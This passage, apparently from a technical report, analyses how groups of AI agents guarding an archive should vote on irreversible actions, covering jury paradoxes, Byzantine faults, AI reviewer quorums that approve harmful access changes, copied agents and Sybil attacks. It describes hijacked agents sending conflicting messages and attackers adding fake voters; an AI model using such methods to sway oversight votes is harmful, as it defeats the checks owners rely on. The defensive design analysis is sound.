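|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12, honest jurors | 4 in 1 billion | 7% |
| 12 of 12, strategic jurors | 0.7% | 35% |
| 7 of 12 | 0.4% | 98% |

When jurors vote strategically, a unanimity rule convicts more innocent people than a bare majority of seven votes, and it lets most of the guilty go free. Under the seven-vote rule, jurors have no reason to vote against their own evidence. A juror's vote decides the verdict only when six of the other 11 vote to convict. In that case, the odds of guilt are 1 to 1 if the juror's own evidence points to innocence and 16 to 1 if it points to guilt.

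As the jury grows, the share of innocent defendants convicted under unanimity rises towards 0.84% in this example, while under the other fixed-percentage rules in the model it falls towards zero. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls this the Jury Paradox.

The archive's owner could run into the same difficulty by requiring all nine alarms for extra safety. An agent that sees no intruder would realise that its vote matters only if the other eight have raised the alarm, and eight alarms out of nine already justify a shutdown. So in equilibrium it would still raise the alarm 7% of the time. A wrongful shutdown would be as likely as under the eight-of-nine rule, about one quiet night in 12 million, but the agents would respond to only 42% of break-ins instead of 77.5%.

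### Shared goals and communication

Strategic voters who share a goal can do at least as well as honest ones under the same rule, as McLennan (1998) shows in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*. When the group uses the strategies that give it the best possible result, no voter can do better by changing strategy alone, because anything better for that voter would be better for everyone. Those strategies are therefore an equilibrium. In the archive, strategic voting under unanimity causes 0.59 units of harm per 1,000 nights, slightly less than the 0.61 for honest voting. An eight-of-nine rule would cause only 0.23, so the unanimity rule is the problem.

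McLennan's argument shows that a good equilibrium exists, but voters may settle on another one. For example, if all nine agents always voted against action under the eight-of-nine rule, no agent could change the result alone, so that would also be an equilibrium. The agents would then never respond to a break-in.

Real jurors can also talk before they vote, and a jury that can't agree usually produces a mistrial instead of an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds each feature to the model in turn. In both cases, Coughlan finds that honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions and that unanimity then works better than any alternative.

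Communication helps because agents can share their readings before they vote. If eight of the nine agents at the archive report an alarm in a straw poll, all nine can see that the evidence justifies a shutdown, and the ninth can vote for it without pretending to have seen an intruder. The unanimity rule then leads to the same decisions as the eight-of-nine rule. This is consistent with the earlier finding that discussion can ruin a unanimity rule. The final votes are no longer independent evidence, but the readings reported in the straw poll still are, as long as the agents report them before they hear one another.

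The remedy depends on the agents sharing a standard of proof. If most agents would act on eight alarms but one requires nine, an agent that saw no intruder might report an alarm in the straw poll to get the cautious agent to agree. Coughlan found that differences like this can prevent honest communication. *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013) describes a different information structure, in which members can share everything honestly even though they may still disagree afterwards.

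*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports that many participants in laboratory juries do vote against their own evidence under unanimity. A system of AI agents can avoid this problem more directly than a jury can, because its owner can ask each agent only for its reading and let a separate program apply the quorum.

### Why confirmations are not enough for a joint action

Some actions work only if several members take part. Suppose two agents each control a site that holds a copy of the archive's keys. Destroying both copies would stop an intruder, but destroying only one would disable that site and leave the intruder free to use the other, so each agent wants to act only if the other does too. The first agent has conclusive evidence of a break-in and sends the second a message, but the network sometimes loses messages.

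Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, after a story about two generals who will win only if they attack together and whose messengers may be captured. When the second agent receives the message, the first doesn't know that it arrived. The second can confirm, but then it doesn't know whether its confirmation arrived. If the first agent acknowledges the confirmation, it doesn't know whether its acknowledgment arrived.

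No finite number of confirmations removes the doubt. Suppose some plan guaranteed that the agents always act together or not at all, and take the case in which they act after the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender would also act if that message were lost. The other agent must then act too, or the guarantee fails. The agents would therefore act after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that we started with the fewest. The only exception is a plan in which they act after no messages at all, and then the second agent would destroy its keys without having heard of any break-in.

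Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses explained the difficulty in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each confirmation adds one level, but guaranteed simultaneous action requires all of them. They proved that messages that might get lost can never create common knowledge. Even messages that always arrive can't create it if their delivery time is uncertain, although they can support weaker coordination, such as acting within a known interval of each other.

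Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that the problem can persist even if an owner accepts a very small chance that one agent acts alone. In a simplified version of his game, each agent gains 1 if both act during a break-in, and an agent loses 2 if it acts alone or when there is no break-in. The first agent's computer automatically reports a break-in to the second agent's. Both computers then confirm every message they receive, and the network loses each message with probability 0.01.

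An agent that hears nothing shouldn't act, because there has almost certainly been no break-in. Now suppose the first agent has sent a report and received no confirmation. Either the report was lost, which has a probability of 0.01, or the report arrived and the confirmation was lost, which has a probability of 0.99 × 0.01. The chance that the report was lost is therefore

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 50.3%.

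In that case the second agent has heard nothing and won't act. If the first agent acted, it would have a 50.3% chance of losing 2 and at most a 49.7% chance of gaining 1, so it shouldn't act either.

The same calculation applies to the second agent when it has sent one confirmation and received no reply, and then to the first agent when it has sent two messages. Rubinstein repeated this argument to show that the agents never act, however many messages get through. After 20 messages, both agents are certain of the break-in and each knows the other is certain, yet neither will destroy its keys. Rubinstein regarded this as a paradox, because people would surely act after enough confirmations.

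The automatic confirmations are part of the problem. Suppose the plan instead allows only one message. The first agent acts after sending it, and the second acts if it arrives. A second agent that receives the message knows that the first will act. The first has a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 2, so it should act too. Sending six copies at once would reduce the chance of acting alone to one in a trillion if copies were lost independently, but a cut cable could stop all six.

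This still leaves a small risk. If a half-finished action would do permanent damage, it is safer to let one device destroy both sets of keys, so that the agents don't have to act together. The agents must then agree on what to tell the device, even though some of them may be faulty.

### Agreement when some members may lie

A broken or hijacked agent can do more damage than a lost message, because it can send different messages to different agents. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). The paper's main result is that a group needs at least 3t + 1 members to reach agreement if t of them may be faulty. The number of faulty members is often written as f, but this report uses f for the false alarm rate.

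A group of three agents can't tolerate even one faulty member. Suppose agent A sends an order to B and C, who tell each other what they heard. All working agents must make the same decision, and if A is working, they must follow its order.

- First suppose that C is faulty. A orders both agents to act, but C tells B that the order was "do not act". B must follow A, so it acts.
- Now suppose that A is faulty. It tells B to act and C not to act, and C reports this truthfully to B. B has received exactly the same messages as before, so it acts again. By the same reasoning, C must follow the order it received from A, so it does nothing.

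The two working agents have made different decisions, so no rule for three members can meet both conditions. The result extends to larger groups. If 3t members could withstand t faults, three computers could each run t of them and together withstand one faulty computer, which the three-member result rules out.

Adding a fourth agent, D, lets B, C and D each take the majority of three versions, one from A and one from each of the other two. If A is working and one of the others lies, the remaining two each still hear two correct versions. If A is faulty, the other three report truthfully, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same decision.

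This proof assumes that agents can lie about what others told them. Digital signatures prevent that, and Lamport and colleagues showed that with signatures and known delivery times, three members can withstand one fault. But when messages can take an unknown time to arrive, the limit of 3t + 1 applies even with signatures because quorums must overlap, as *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) explains.

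Suppose the group makes a decision once q of its n members have signed it. Faulty members may never reply, so the group can't count on more than n − t signatures, and q must be no larger than that. Any two sets of q members share at least 2q − n members. If all the shared members were faulty, they could sign two conflicting decisions. To prevent this, the overlap must be larger than t:

2q − n > t.

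The largest possible q is n − t, and substituting it into this condition gives n > 3t. The smallest group that can withstand t faults therefore has 3t + 1 members and a quorum of 2t + 1.

For example, a quorum of five isn't enough for nine archive agents, even if only one is faulty. That agent could sign "act" with four others and "do not act" with the remaining four, and each side would have five signatures. With a quorum of six, any two quorums share at least three agents, which is enough to withstand two faults.

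Byzantine agreement is possible even though a coordinated attack can't be guaranteed, because Byzantine protocols assume that messages between working members eventually arrive, and they don't require everyone to act at the same moment.

### Honest members who are wrong

A group can agree on a wrong decision even when every member follows the protocol. He and Yu describe AI reviewers that must approve a change to a computer system. They all receive the same request, which would give an account write access to a part of the system that should be isolated from it. Each reviewer follows the protocol, signs one answer and replies on time, yet a quorum approves the request and removes the isolation. He and Yu call this the Honest Quorum Problem, where "honest" means only that a member follows the protocol.

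Their proof that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness holds even when no member is faulty. If enough honest reviewers approve a harmful change, the protocol will make every working machine record the same harmful decision. A better way of counting signatures can't solve this, because the same signatures could come from reviewers who are right or wrong, and a rule based only on signatures must treat both cases alike. Guaranteeing correctness requires something else, such as a trustworthy check of the change itself, independent evidence, or a limit on how many honest reviewers can be wrong at once.

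He and Yu develop the last option. Let e be the largest number of honest members who might approve the same harmful action, and u the largest number who might fail to approve a good one. Both limits can fail with some small probability that the owner has to choose. The quorum must then satisfy

- q > t + e, so that faulty and mistaken members together can't approve a harmful action
- q > (n + t)/2, so that the group can't approve two conflicting decisions
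- q ≤ n − t − u, so that the group can still approve a good action.

The second condition doesn't contain e, because an honest member who is wrong still signs only one answer. Mistakes can therefore make the group's decision wrong without making its members disagree.

In one of He and Yu's examples, one of seven reviewers may be faulty. If all seven are copies of one model, up to five honest reviewers might approve the same harmful change and two might fail to approve a good one. No quorum works, because the first condition requires all seven signatures and the third allows at most four. He and Yu suppose that with several models and data sources, only two honest reviewers might approve the same harmful change and one might fail to approve a good one. A quorum of five then satisfies all three conditions. They made up the numbers to illustrate the method, so the example isn't evidence that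 mixing models reduces errors this much.

For the archive, the first condition can include the strength of the evidence. Suppose t agents are faulty and always raise the alarm, while the rest are independent. When q agents report "act", at least q − t of the alarms come from working agents, and n − q agents disagree. The margin among the working agents is therefore at least

2q − n − t.

Agreement requires this number to be at least 1. Reaching the archive's required evidence, R = 99,900, takes a margin of 6. Eight alarms out of nine are still enough if one agent is faulty. With two faulty agents, the owner would need all nine alarms, so either faulty agent could prevent a shutdown by staying silent.

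If the group must also be able to act when all t faulty agents stay silent and u working agents miss the intruder, it needs at least 3t + 2u + 6 members. With two faulty agents, that is 12 members if no working agent misses the intruder and 14 if one does, compared with seven and nine for agreement alone.

If a corrupted log misleads all nine agents, e is 9 and no quorum satisfies He and Yu's first condition. They recommend estimating e and u on cases with known answers, and repeating the test whenever a model, tool or data source changes. A few hundred cases are too few to show that wrongful approvals happen only once in a million. The limit on faulty members is also hard to verify, especially if an attacker can add members by running the same program under several names.

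## Theory: observers that can be copied

An AI agent is a program, so the owner of the archive could start a hundred more in minutes. A copy runs the same program as another agent, so it makes the same decision when given the same input. What a copy adds to the evidence depends on when it is made, what it observes, and who controls it.

### What a copy adds

Suppose one agent reads the night's log and raises the alarm. The owner then makes eight copies of the agent, which read the same log. All nine report "act", but the copies would have done so whether or not the first agent was right. The nine alarms therefore have a likelihood ratio of 9, the same as one alarm. If the owner applied the eight-of-nine rule to these reports, the keys would disappear on one quiet night in ten, causing about 10,000 units of harm per 1,000 nights.

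Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies that read the same log can disagree. Running more copies averages out the random part of their errors, and only experiments can show how large that part is. But even a million runs would only show how often the model reports "act" for that log. If the model misinterprets the log, most of the runs will be wrong.

Copies that each read a separate sensor add evidence, because a random fault in one sensor doesn't affect the others. But they still share the program's errors of reasoning. Suppose the archive undergoes maintenance on 2% of nights, and every copy mistakes it for a break-in. Each copy has the usual rates overall (h = 0.9, f = 0.1), and its other errors come from its own sensor. Nine alarms then have a likelihood ratio of about 20, because the shared mistake limits how much evidence agreement can provide, as any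 common cause does.

An attacker can also add copies. Suppose eight of the nine agents are one attacker's program, which reports "act" every night under eight names. Only the ninth agent's report provides evidence, but the count of "act" reports reaches eight whatever the ninth agent reports.

| Source of nine alarms | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Nine independent agents | 387 million |
| One agent and eight copies that read the same log | 9 |
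| Nine copies with separate sensors that all misread maintenance | 20 |
| One genuine agent and eight names run by an attacker | 9 |

### Psy-Kosh's problem

Copies also make it harder to say what a single agent is deciding, because the agent can infer the others' choices from its own. The same difficulty arises for ordinary people in Psy-Kosh's problem, named after the online commenter who proposed it.

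Ten people want a charity to receive as much money as possible. They can agree on a plan before an organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. The organiser randomly picks one of them to be a decider if the coin lands heads, or nine if it lands tails. Each person learns whether they are a decider, but not how the coin landed. Every decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the charity receives the following amounts.

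| | One decider (heads) | Nine deciders (tails) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say "yea" | 100 | 1,000 |
| All deciders say "nay" | 700 | 700 |
| The deciders disagree | cannot happen | 0 |

A policy is a rule, fixed before any observation, that assigns an action to each possible observation. Always saying "yea" is worth 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = 550 and always saying "nay" is worth 700, so the ten people should agree on "nay".

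Now one of them learns that she is a decider. This happens to her 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads, so by Bayes' rule the chance of tails is now 90%. "Yea" seems to be worth

0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910,

which is more than 700. But every other decider can make the same calculation. If they all switch to "yea", the charity will receive 550 on average, and they will have lost 150 by reasoning from correct information.

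The 90% is right. The 910 is an average over the decisions in 20 equally likely games. In ten of them the coin lands heads, and each person is the only decider once. In the other ten it lands tails, and each person is left out once. The heads games contain ten decisions and the tails games 90. If everyone says "yea", the average donation per decision is (90 × 1,000 + 10 × 100)/100 = 910. But the charity receives only 20 donations, which average 550. The 910 counts every tails donation nine times, once for each person who helped to decide it.

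So if everyone's policy is "yea", a decider is right to expect a donation of 910, and someone left out is right to expect 190. Each person is equally likely to be a decider or to be left out, so the overall expected donation is the average of the two, 550.

### What the decider controls

Comparing 910 with 700 is valid only if the other deciders will all switch to "yea" when this one does. If they will keep to the plan and say "nay" whatever she does, then her saying "yea" means that the deciders disagree after tails and the charity receives nothing, so "yea" is worth only 0.1 × 100 = 10. She can therefore accept that tails is 90% likely and still have a strong reason to say "nay".

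If the group's plan were "yea", the worse plan, the same reasoning would keep the group from changing it. A decider who expected the others to say "yea" would get 910 by joining them and only 70 by saying "nay". Both plans are equilibria, and McLennan's result guarantees only that the best plan is an equilibrium.

If the decider's choice settles what everyone chooses, it does so in all 20 games, including those in which she is left out and somebody else decides, so its value is 550. The calculation that gives 910 treats her choice as controlling the other deciders but leaves out the games in which she isn't one of them.

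On this view, the problem is about correlated choices and doesn't depend on consciousness or personal identity. In an older version that uses copies, a coin toss determines whether 18 copies of an agent wake in green rooms and two in red ones, or the reverse. The copies in green rooms can give $1 to everyone in a green room by taking $3 from everyone in a red room. Before the toss, this policy has an expected value of −$20, but a copy that wakes in a green room and updates on that calculates +$5.60. Psy-Kosh's version has the same conflict without copying. In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) argues more generally that reasoning from one's own existence or position is ordinary inference about an uncertain selection process, and would apply equally to things that observe nothing.

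### Deciding by policy

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory avoids the conflict by evaluating only policies, always using the probabilities from before any observation. Benja Fallenstein's simplified version, SUDT, lists the possible worlds and their probabilities, the situations in which someone might have to decide, the actions available in each situation, and the value of every outcome. It then selects the policy with the highest expected value.

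Psy-Kosh's problem has ten situations, one for each person who might become a decider, and so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies that don't use chance. If nobody plans to say "yea", the group gets 700. If one person does, it gets 355 on average, because the deciders then usually disagree after tails. If nine do, it averages 130, and if all ten do, it averages 550. The group should therefore agree on "nay" and keep to it.

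An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. The eight-of-nine rule, for example, is a policy that responds to the number of alarms. The agent judges each response by how well it would work across all the cases that seemed possible at the start, so the result depends heavily on the original probabilities. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, an online essay, describes the resulting trade-off, in which fixing a later action in advance protects a plan from later temptation but gives up the value of letting that action depend on new information.

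*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) reaches similar conclusions for agents that may have copies. Its main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Some philosophers say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one half, because she always knew she would wake. Others say one third, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

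Armstrong sidesteps the dispute by asking what Beauty should pay for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she can buy one at price x whenever she wakes, and all the money goes to a single cause. After tails she buys twice and gains 2(1 − x), and after heads she buys once and loses x. The average gain is

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she cares instead about the average welfare of her copies, the second purchase doesn't double the gain, and she should buy only below £1/2. Both prices follow from the even odds on the coin, together with what Beauty wants.

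This explains why Psy-Kosh's deciders should not let the number of deciders count in favour of tails. Together they produce one donation, however many take part. If each decider kept the money personally instead, "yea" would be worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 455 to each person beforehand, and "nay" only 350. The policy and the updated calculation would then agree on "yea". Destroying the archive's keys is like the donation because it happens once, however many copies give the order.

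Armstrong extends the method to agents that are not identical by using what he calls a self-confirming linking, a belief about how the agents' decisions are related that comes true if they all hold it. Two identical agents with the same belief will reason alike, so the belief that they will decide alike comes true, while the belief that they will decide differently does not. Agents that follow anthropic decision theory adopt self-confirming linkings with any other agent that would do the same, then maximise expected value using the probabilities an outsider would assign. In Psy-Kosh's problem they could adopt the linking that all deciders choose alike, which leaves a choice between expected values of 550 and 700. Armstrong doesn't claim that the theory is ideal. It leaves open how unequal agents should divide the gains from cooperating, and he doesn't work out what to do if a linking is only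 probable.

Another proposal keeps the updated probabilities but divides responsibility for the result. If nine people decide together, each counts one ninth of the donation. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = 110, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = 140. These are one fifth of the policy calculation's 550 and 700, because dividing by the number of deciders cancels the extra weight that updating gave to tails. But someone who cares about the charity has no obvious reason to value a donation at a ninth of its size, except that doing so gives the same answer as the policy calculation.

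### Is it a mistake to update?

The case for keeping to the policy is harder to accept in a related problem, counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks an agent for $1. After tails, it pays the agent $5 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2. But an agent that sees heads knows that paying will only lose it $1.

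Psy-Kosh's problem has the same structure. Compared with "yea", saying "nay" loses 300 if there are nine deciders and gains 600 if there is one. This is an average gain of 150 before the toss, but an average loss of 210 from the viewpoint of someone who has just learned she is a decider. Learning this makes the favourable case unlikely, while seeing heads in the predictor's problem rules it out. Anyone who says "nay" purely because it is the better policy therefore has a reason to pay the predictor too.

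Some philosophers would give up the policy rather than the update. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an online essay, defends combining such updates with evidential decision theory, which recommends whichever action would be the best news about the outcome. Someone who reasons this way treats her own "yea" as evidence that the others will say "yea" too, and arrives at 910. The essay argues that beliefs need their own justification, and that awkward decisions don't show that a rule for forming beliefs is wrong. It also describes the subject as too complicated for the confidence that people on either side often express.

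The owner of the archive can leave much of this unsettled. It might be rational for a decider inside the game to say "yea", but the owner writes the agents' instructions before any of them has observed anything, when the comparison is 550 with 700. The disagreement matters more for agents free to rewrite or reinterpret their instructions during the night, because an agent that updates might depart from a good policy for reasons it finds convincing.

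### The absent-minded driver

A single agent can have the same trouble if it can't tell one occasion for acting from another. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who must leave the highway at the second exit to get home (payoff 4). The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and if he passes both exits he must stay at a motel (payoff 1). Turning off and passing the second exit are both irreversible. The driver can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

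If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. Let p be the probability that he continues at any exit. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and reaches the motel if he continues twice, so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A fair coin would give 1.25.

Now suppose the driver reaches an exit. With p = 2/3, he always comes to the first exit and comes to the second two thirds of the time, so it is reasonable to give the first a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he then chooses a new p as though it would apply from here on, his expected payoff is

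0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p),

which is greatest at p = 1/3. He has learned nothing he didn't expect when he made his plan, yet he now wants to exit twice as often. A driver who always continued with probability 1/3 would get only 1 on average. He could adjust his beliefs to the new p and recalculate until the two agreed, which happens at p = 4/9, but that is worth 1.19, still less than the original plan.

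Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency. The driver can choose only what he does at the exit in front of him, and should take his behaviour at the other exit as given. If he will continue there with probability 2/3, then continuing past the first exit is worth ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and continuing now is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. As in Psy-Kosh's problem, the inconsistency arises only when someone updates as an individual and then chooses as though for every occasion at once.

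Piccione and Rubinstein show that the best plan is consistent if the driver at each exit counts as a separate decision-maker. Their reply to the discussion, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), explains that they aimed to expose weaknesses in the usual model of forgetful decision-makers. It also cites Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the forgetful person stands for an organisation whose members share a goal and act at different times on one simple set of instructions. Copies of an AI agent closely resemble the members of such an organisation.

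An archive agent that restarts from the same saved state before every check faces the same problem as the driver. Suppose that destroying the keys at the first check would lose everything, so the agent should do it at the second, after a backup has finished. With the driver's payoffs, the agent can expect at most 4/3 if it relies on memory alone. If it could read a counter that recorded each check, it would get 4. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such devices to avoid weighing better memory against its cost, but a counter would cost the owner of an archive almost nothing.

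### When the quorum changes

None of this affects the eight-of-nine rule as long as the number of agents is fixed and one collector receives all the reports. A policy for the collector says, for each possible number of alarms j, whether to act. Its expected benefit compared with never acting is the sum, over every j at which it acts, of

P(right and j alarms) × cost of a missed action − P(wrong and j alarms) × cost of a wrong action.

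Each term covers only the nights with exactly j alarms, so the best policy is to act at every j for which the term is positive. Dividing the term by the probability of j alarms gives the comparison the collector would make after updating on those alarms, so the two methods give the same k. The collector makes one decision a night in both states, so neither state gets extra weight from having more decision-makers.

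They can disagree if the number of decision-makers depends on the state. Suppose the archive keeps 100 identical agents in reserve. The system wakes one at random on a quiet night, but wakes 20 during a break-in because of the extra traffic. The awake agents all read the same log, and each can destroy the keys but can't see how many others are awake. A certain log entry appears during 90% of break-ins and on 0.009% of quiet nights, so its likelihood ratio is 10,000. This is well below R = 99,900, so the owner should want the agents to ignore it.

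Being awake gives an agent further evidence. It had a 1% chance of waking if the night was quiet and a 20% chance if there was a break-in, a ratio of 20. Combined with the log entry, this gives a ratio of 200,000, which is above R, so the agent destroys the keys. But some agent is awake every night, and all of them reason alike, so one would destroy the keys whenever the entry appeared. This would cause about 9 units of harm per 1,000 nights, compared with 1 for never acting.

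The number of agents awake is excellent evidence for anyone who can see it. A collector that saw 20 awake would know there was a break-in and could act on that alone. The mistake is counting "I am awake" as evidence 20 times when the group acts only once. A system that starts more agents under load should therefore send their number to the collector and let the agents only report.

Policy and updating can also lead to different decisions when the number of agents is fixed but each decides alone. Suppose nine agents have separate sensors, each with h = 0.9 and f = 0.000009. One alarm has a likelihood ratio of 100,000, which is just enough to justify a shutdown. If only one agent can act, the expected harm per 1,000 nights is slightly below 1, so the agent is barely worth having. If all nine follow the same rule and can act alone, wrongful shutdowns become nine times as common, and the expected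 harm rises to about 8.

An agent that takes the other eight into account should hold back if they will act on an alarm, because they will catch any real break-in, and act if they won't. Identical agents with identical information can't settle this by reasoning, because they will all reach the same conclusion.

### When identical copies should act at random

Copies can sometimes divide a task by chance. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, give the example of two identical self-driving taxis. One group of people needs to go home and another needs to go to work, and each trip is worth 1. If both taxis run the same program and make the same choice, only one group travels. If each goes to work with probability p, the expected value is

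1 + 2p(1 − p),

which is greatest when each tosses a fair coin. The taxis then achieve 1.5 on average. A plan that sent one taxi to each group would achieve 2, but they need some difference between them to follow it.

If both groups are so large that each needs two taxis, tossing coins becomes the worst policy the taxis can share. They would go to the same place only half the time, and otherwise neither group could travel. It is best to give both taxis a fixed instruction that sends them to the same group. Randomizing helps identical copies when they need to act differently, as the driver wants to at the two exits, but it hurts when they need to act alike, as Psy-Kosh's deciders do. The deciders' best shared policy is therefore a definite "nay".

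Copies may do better by all taking the same action, which they can do reliably, even when the highest reward requires them to act differently. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots get a reward of 1 if all of them choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. If each robot tried for the higher reward by choosing b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise, they would succeed only 39% of the time, so that reward would have to exceed 2.58 to make the attempt worthwhile.

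The main theorem concerns groups that share a goal and use the same policy. McLennan's argument covers the best strategies overall. Emmons and colleagues show that a policy is also an equilibrium if it merely beats every slightly different policy that the whole group could adopt. If it weren't an equilibrium, one agent could do better by switching to another action. All the agents could then shift a tiny amount of probability to that action. For a small enough shift, exactly one agent's behaviour is far more likely to change than two or more agents' behaviour, so the group would gain on average. This contradicts the assumption that no small shared change is an improvement.

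Once an owner has trained one policy for all copies to such a point, retraining a single copy therefore can't improve the group, and at least two must change. The equilibrium can still be fragile. If one taxi begins to favour work even slightly, the other does best by always going home. Emmons and colleagues prove that, apart from certain special cases, the best shared policy withstands small joint changes of this kind only if it involves no randomness. In their simulations of games with random payoffs, the best shared policy they found involved randomness, and so was fragile, in 36% to 60% of games, depending on the numbers of players and actions.

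For an irreversible action, labeling the copies is safer than having each one decide at random whether to act. Suppose exactly one of nine copies should send the command that destroys the keys, because a second command would also wipe the backups. If each copy sends it with probability 1/9, exactly one does so 39% of the time, none does 35% of the time, and two or more do 26% of the time. If the owner instead numbers the copies and instructs number 1 to send the command, exactly one copy sends it. All nine still run the same program, but each receives a different number as input.

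### Votes without observers

Labels help only if the owner controls who gets them. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur analysed the case where the owner lacks this control. He considered a network whose members know one another only through messages, and asked how a member could tell whether two names belong to two separate machines.

A system could require each name to pass a test that uses up computing power, storage or communication capacity. But a machine with ten times the minimum resources can pass ten tests at once and claim ten names. If the tests happen at different times, even a weak machine can pass them one after another and claim as many names as it likes. Members could instead accept any newcomer that enough existing members vouch for, but an attacker with that many names can vouch for unlimited new ones. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities,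 such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the members' resources are and how well they coordinate their tests.

The form of the quorum determines what an attacker can do with the extra names. If the archive acts on any eight alarms, eight false names can destroy the keys when nothing is wrong. If it requires eight ninths of all members to report "act", an attacker would need 72 false names to overrule nine silent agents. But under the percentage rule, just two false names that never report could prevent a shutdown, because nine alarms out of 11 is only 82%, below the required 89%.

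The owner of a private archive can act as the central authority. Each of the nine machines can hold its own signing key, and the collector can count one vote per key registered by the owner and ignore all other messages. If somebody copies a machine's software along with its key, the copy's signature counts as the same vote. An attacker who steals eight registered keys can still authorize the shutdown, so the owner has to protect the keys as carefully as the sensors.

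Open networks, which anyone can join, can base each member's influence on a resource that is expensive to duplicate. Bitcoin, a digital currency that Satoshi Nakamoto proposed in 2008, gives influence in proportion to computing work, so one machine gains nothing by using a thousand names. Other systems use money that members have deposited and can lose. These methods limit how much control an attacker can buy, but they don't measure accuracy, since having more computers doesn't make a member better at recognising a break-in.

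For the evidence itself, the right things to count are separate sources of information and separate ways of going wrong. He and Yu try to count these with their structural cut.

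## Experiments with people and animals

Two separate observers can make the same mistake if they look at the same blurred photograph. The benefit of a quorum depends on how often its members make the same mistake. That rate can't be derived from theory, but experiments with students, radiologists, laboratory juries and animals give some idea of it.

### People and fish watching for predators

In 2013, Max Wolf and colleagues briefly showed images to groups of people and asked each person to vote privately on whether a predator was present. Everyone then learned how the others had voted and voted again. In the model behind the experiment, people vote "yes" the second time only if a large enough share of the group did so the first time (Olson 2013, *Bigger groups make better decisions*).

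In Olson's example, each of 65 people detects a predator with probability h = 0.6 and raises a false alarm for a safe image with probability f = 0.3. If their errors are independent, a group with a quorum of 45% (30 votes), halfway between the two rates, detects about 99% of predators and raises a false alarm for less than 1% of safe images. With a quorum of 65%, above both rates, it detects only about a fifth of predators, far fewer than one person alone. With a quorum of 20%, below both rates, it raises a false alarm for about 97% of safe images.

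The participants improved on their second vote, with more correct detections and fewer false alarms. Each group's measured quorum, the share of "yes" votes that persuaded people to vote "yes", lay between its hit rate and its false alarm rate. Marshall and colleagues derive this range for large groups. It is wide, so the result shows that people avoid the worst quorums but doesn't show that they find the best one.

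The order in which people answer can also matter. In a later predator experiment, *Self-organized flexible leadership promotes collective intelligence in human groups*, 219 students in 11 groups saw each image for two seconds. They had five seconds to answer alone, then 12 seconds to answer again as a group. In the second round, students who had been wrong alone tended to wait longer, and those who answered late were more likely to change their minds. This is the favourable case Stickler and colleagues mention, in which the best informed decide first. When the mistaken students answered early instead, the group gained less and sometimes did worse than before. The pattern depends on people sensing when they are unsure, and it didn't appear in the shorter first round.

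Researchers compared how wild fish shoals responded to bird attacks and to harmless flybys, across more than 200 events according to Science of Intelligence's *Better together*. Humboldt University of Berlin's *To spray or not to spray* reports that larger shoals dived in response to more of the real attacks and decided faster than smaller shoals, with the same false alarm rate.

That constant rate is hard to explain with a simple quorum. If a fixed number of alarmed fish set off the dive and their errors were independent, larger shoals would raise more false alarms, because more fish could err. If a fixed share between f and h set it off, larger shoals would raise fewer. The fish may share many false alarms, since one shadow can startle them all, but comparing shoal sizes doesn't show whether they do.

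### Radiologists reading the same mammograms

A radiologist who reads a screening mammogram decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used 16,813 such decisions, made by 101 radiologists on 182 mammograms. Each mammogram had an average of 92 independent readings, and the researchers knew which patients had cancer.

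The researchers drew groups of up to 15 radiologists at random and combined their readings in three ways. The majority rule recalled a patient if more than half the group would. The quorum rule set the required share halfway between the group's average hit rate and its average false alarm rate. The researchers estimated these rates from half the mammograms and applied the resulting threshold to the other half. The weighted quorum rule also gave more weight to radiologists who had been more accurate on the first half. The researchers repeated the procedure 2,500 times for each rule and group size.

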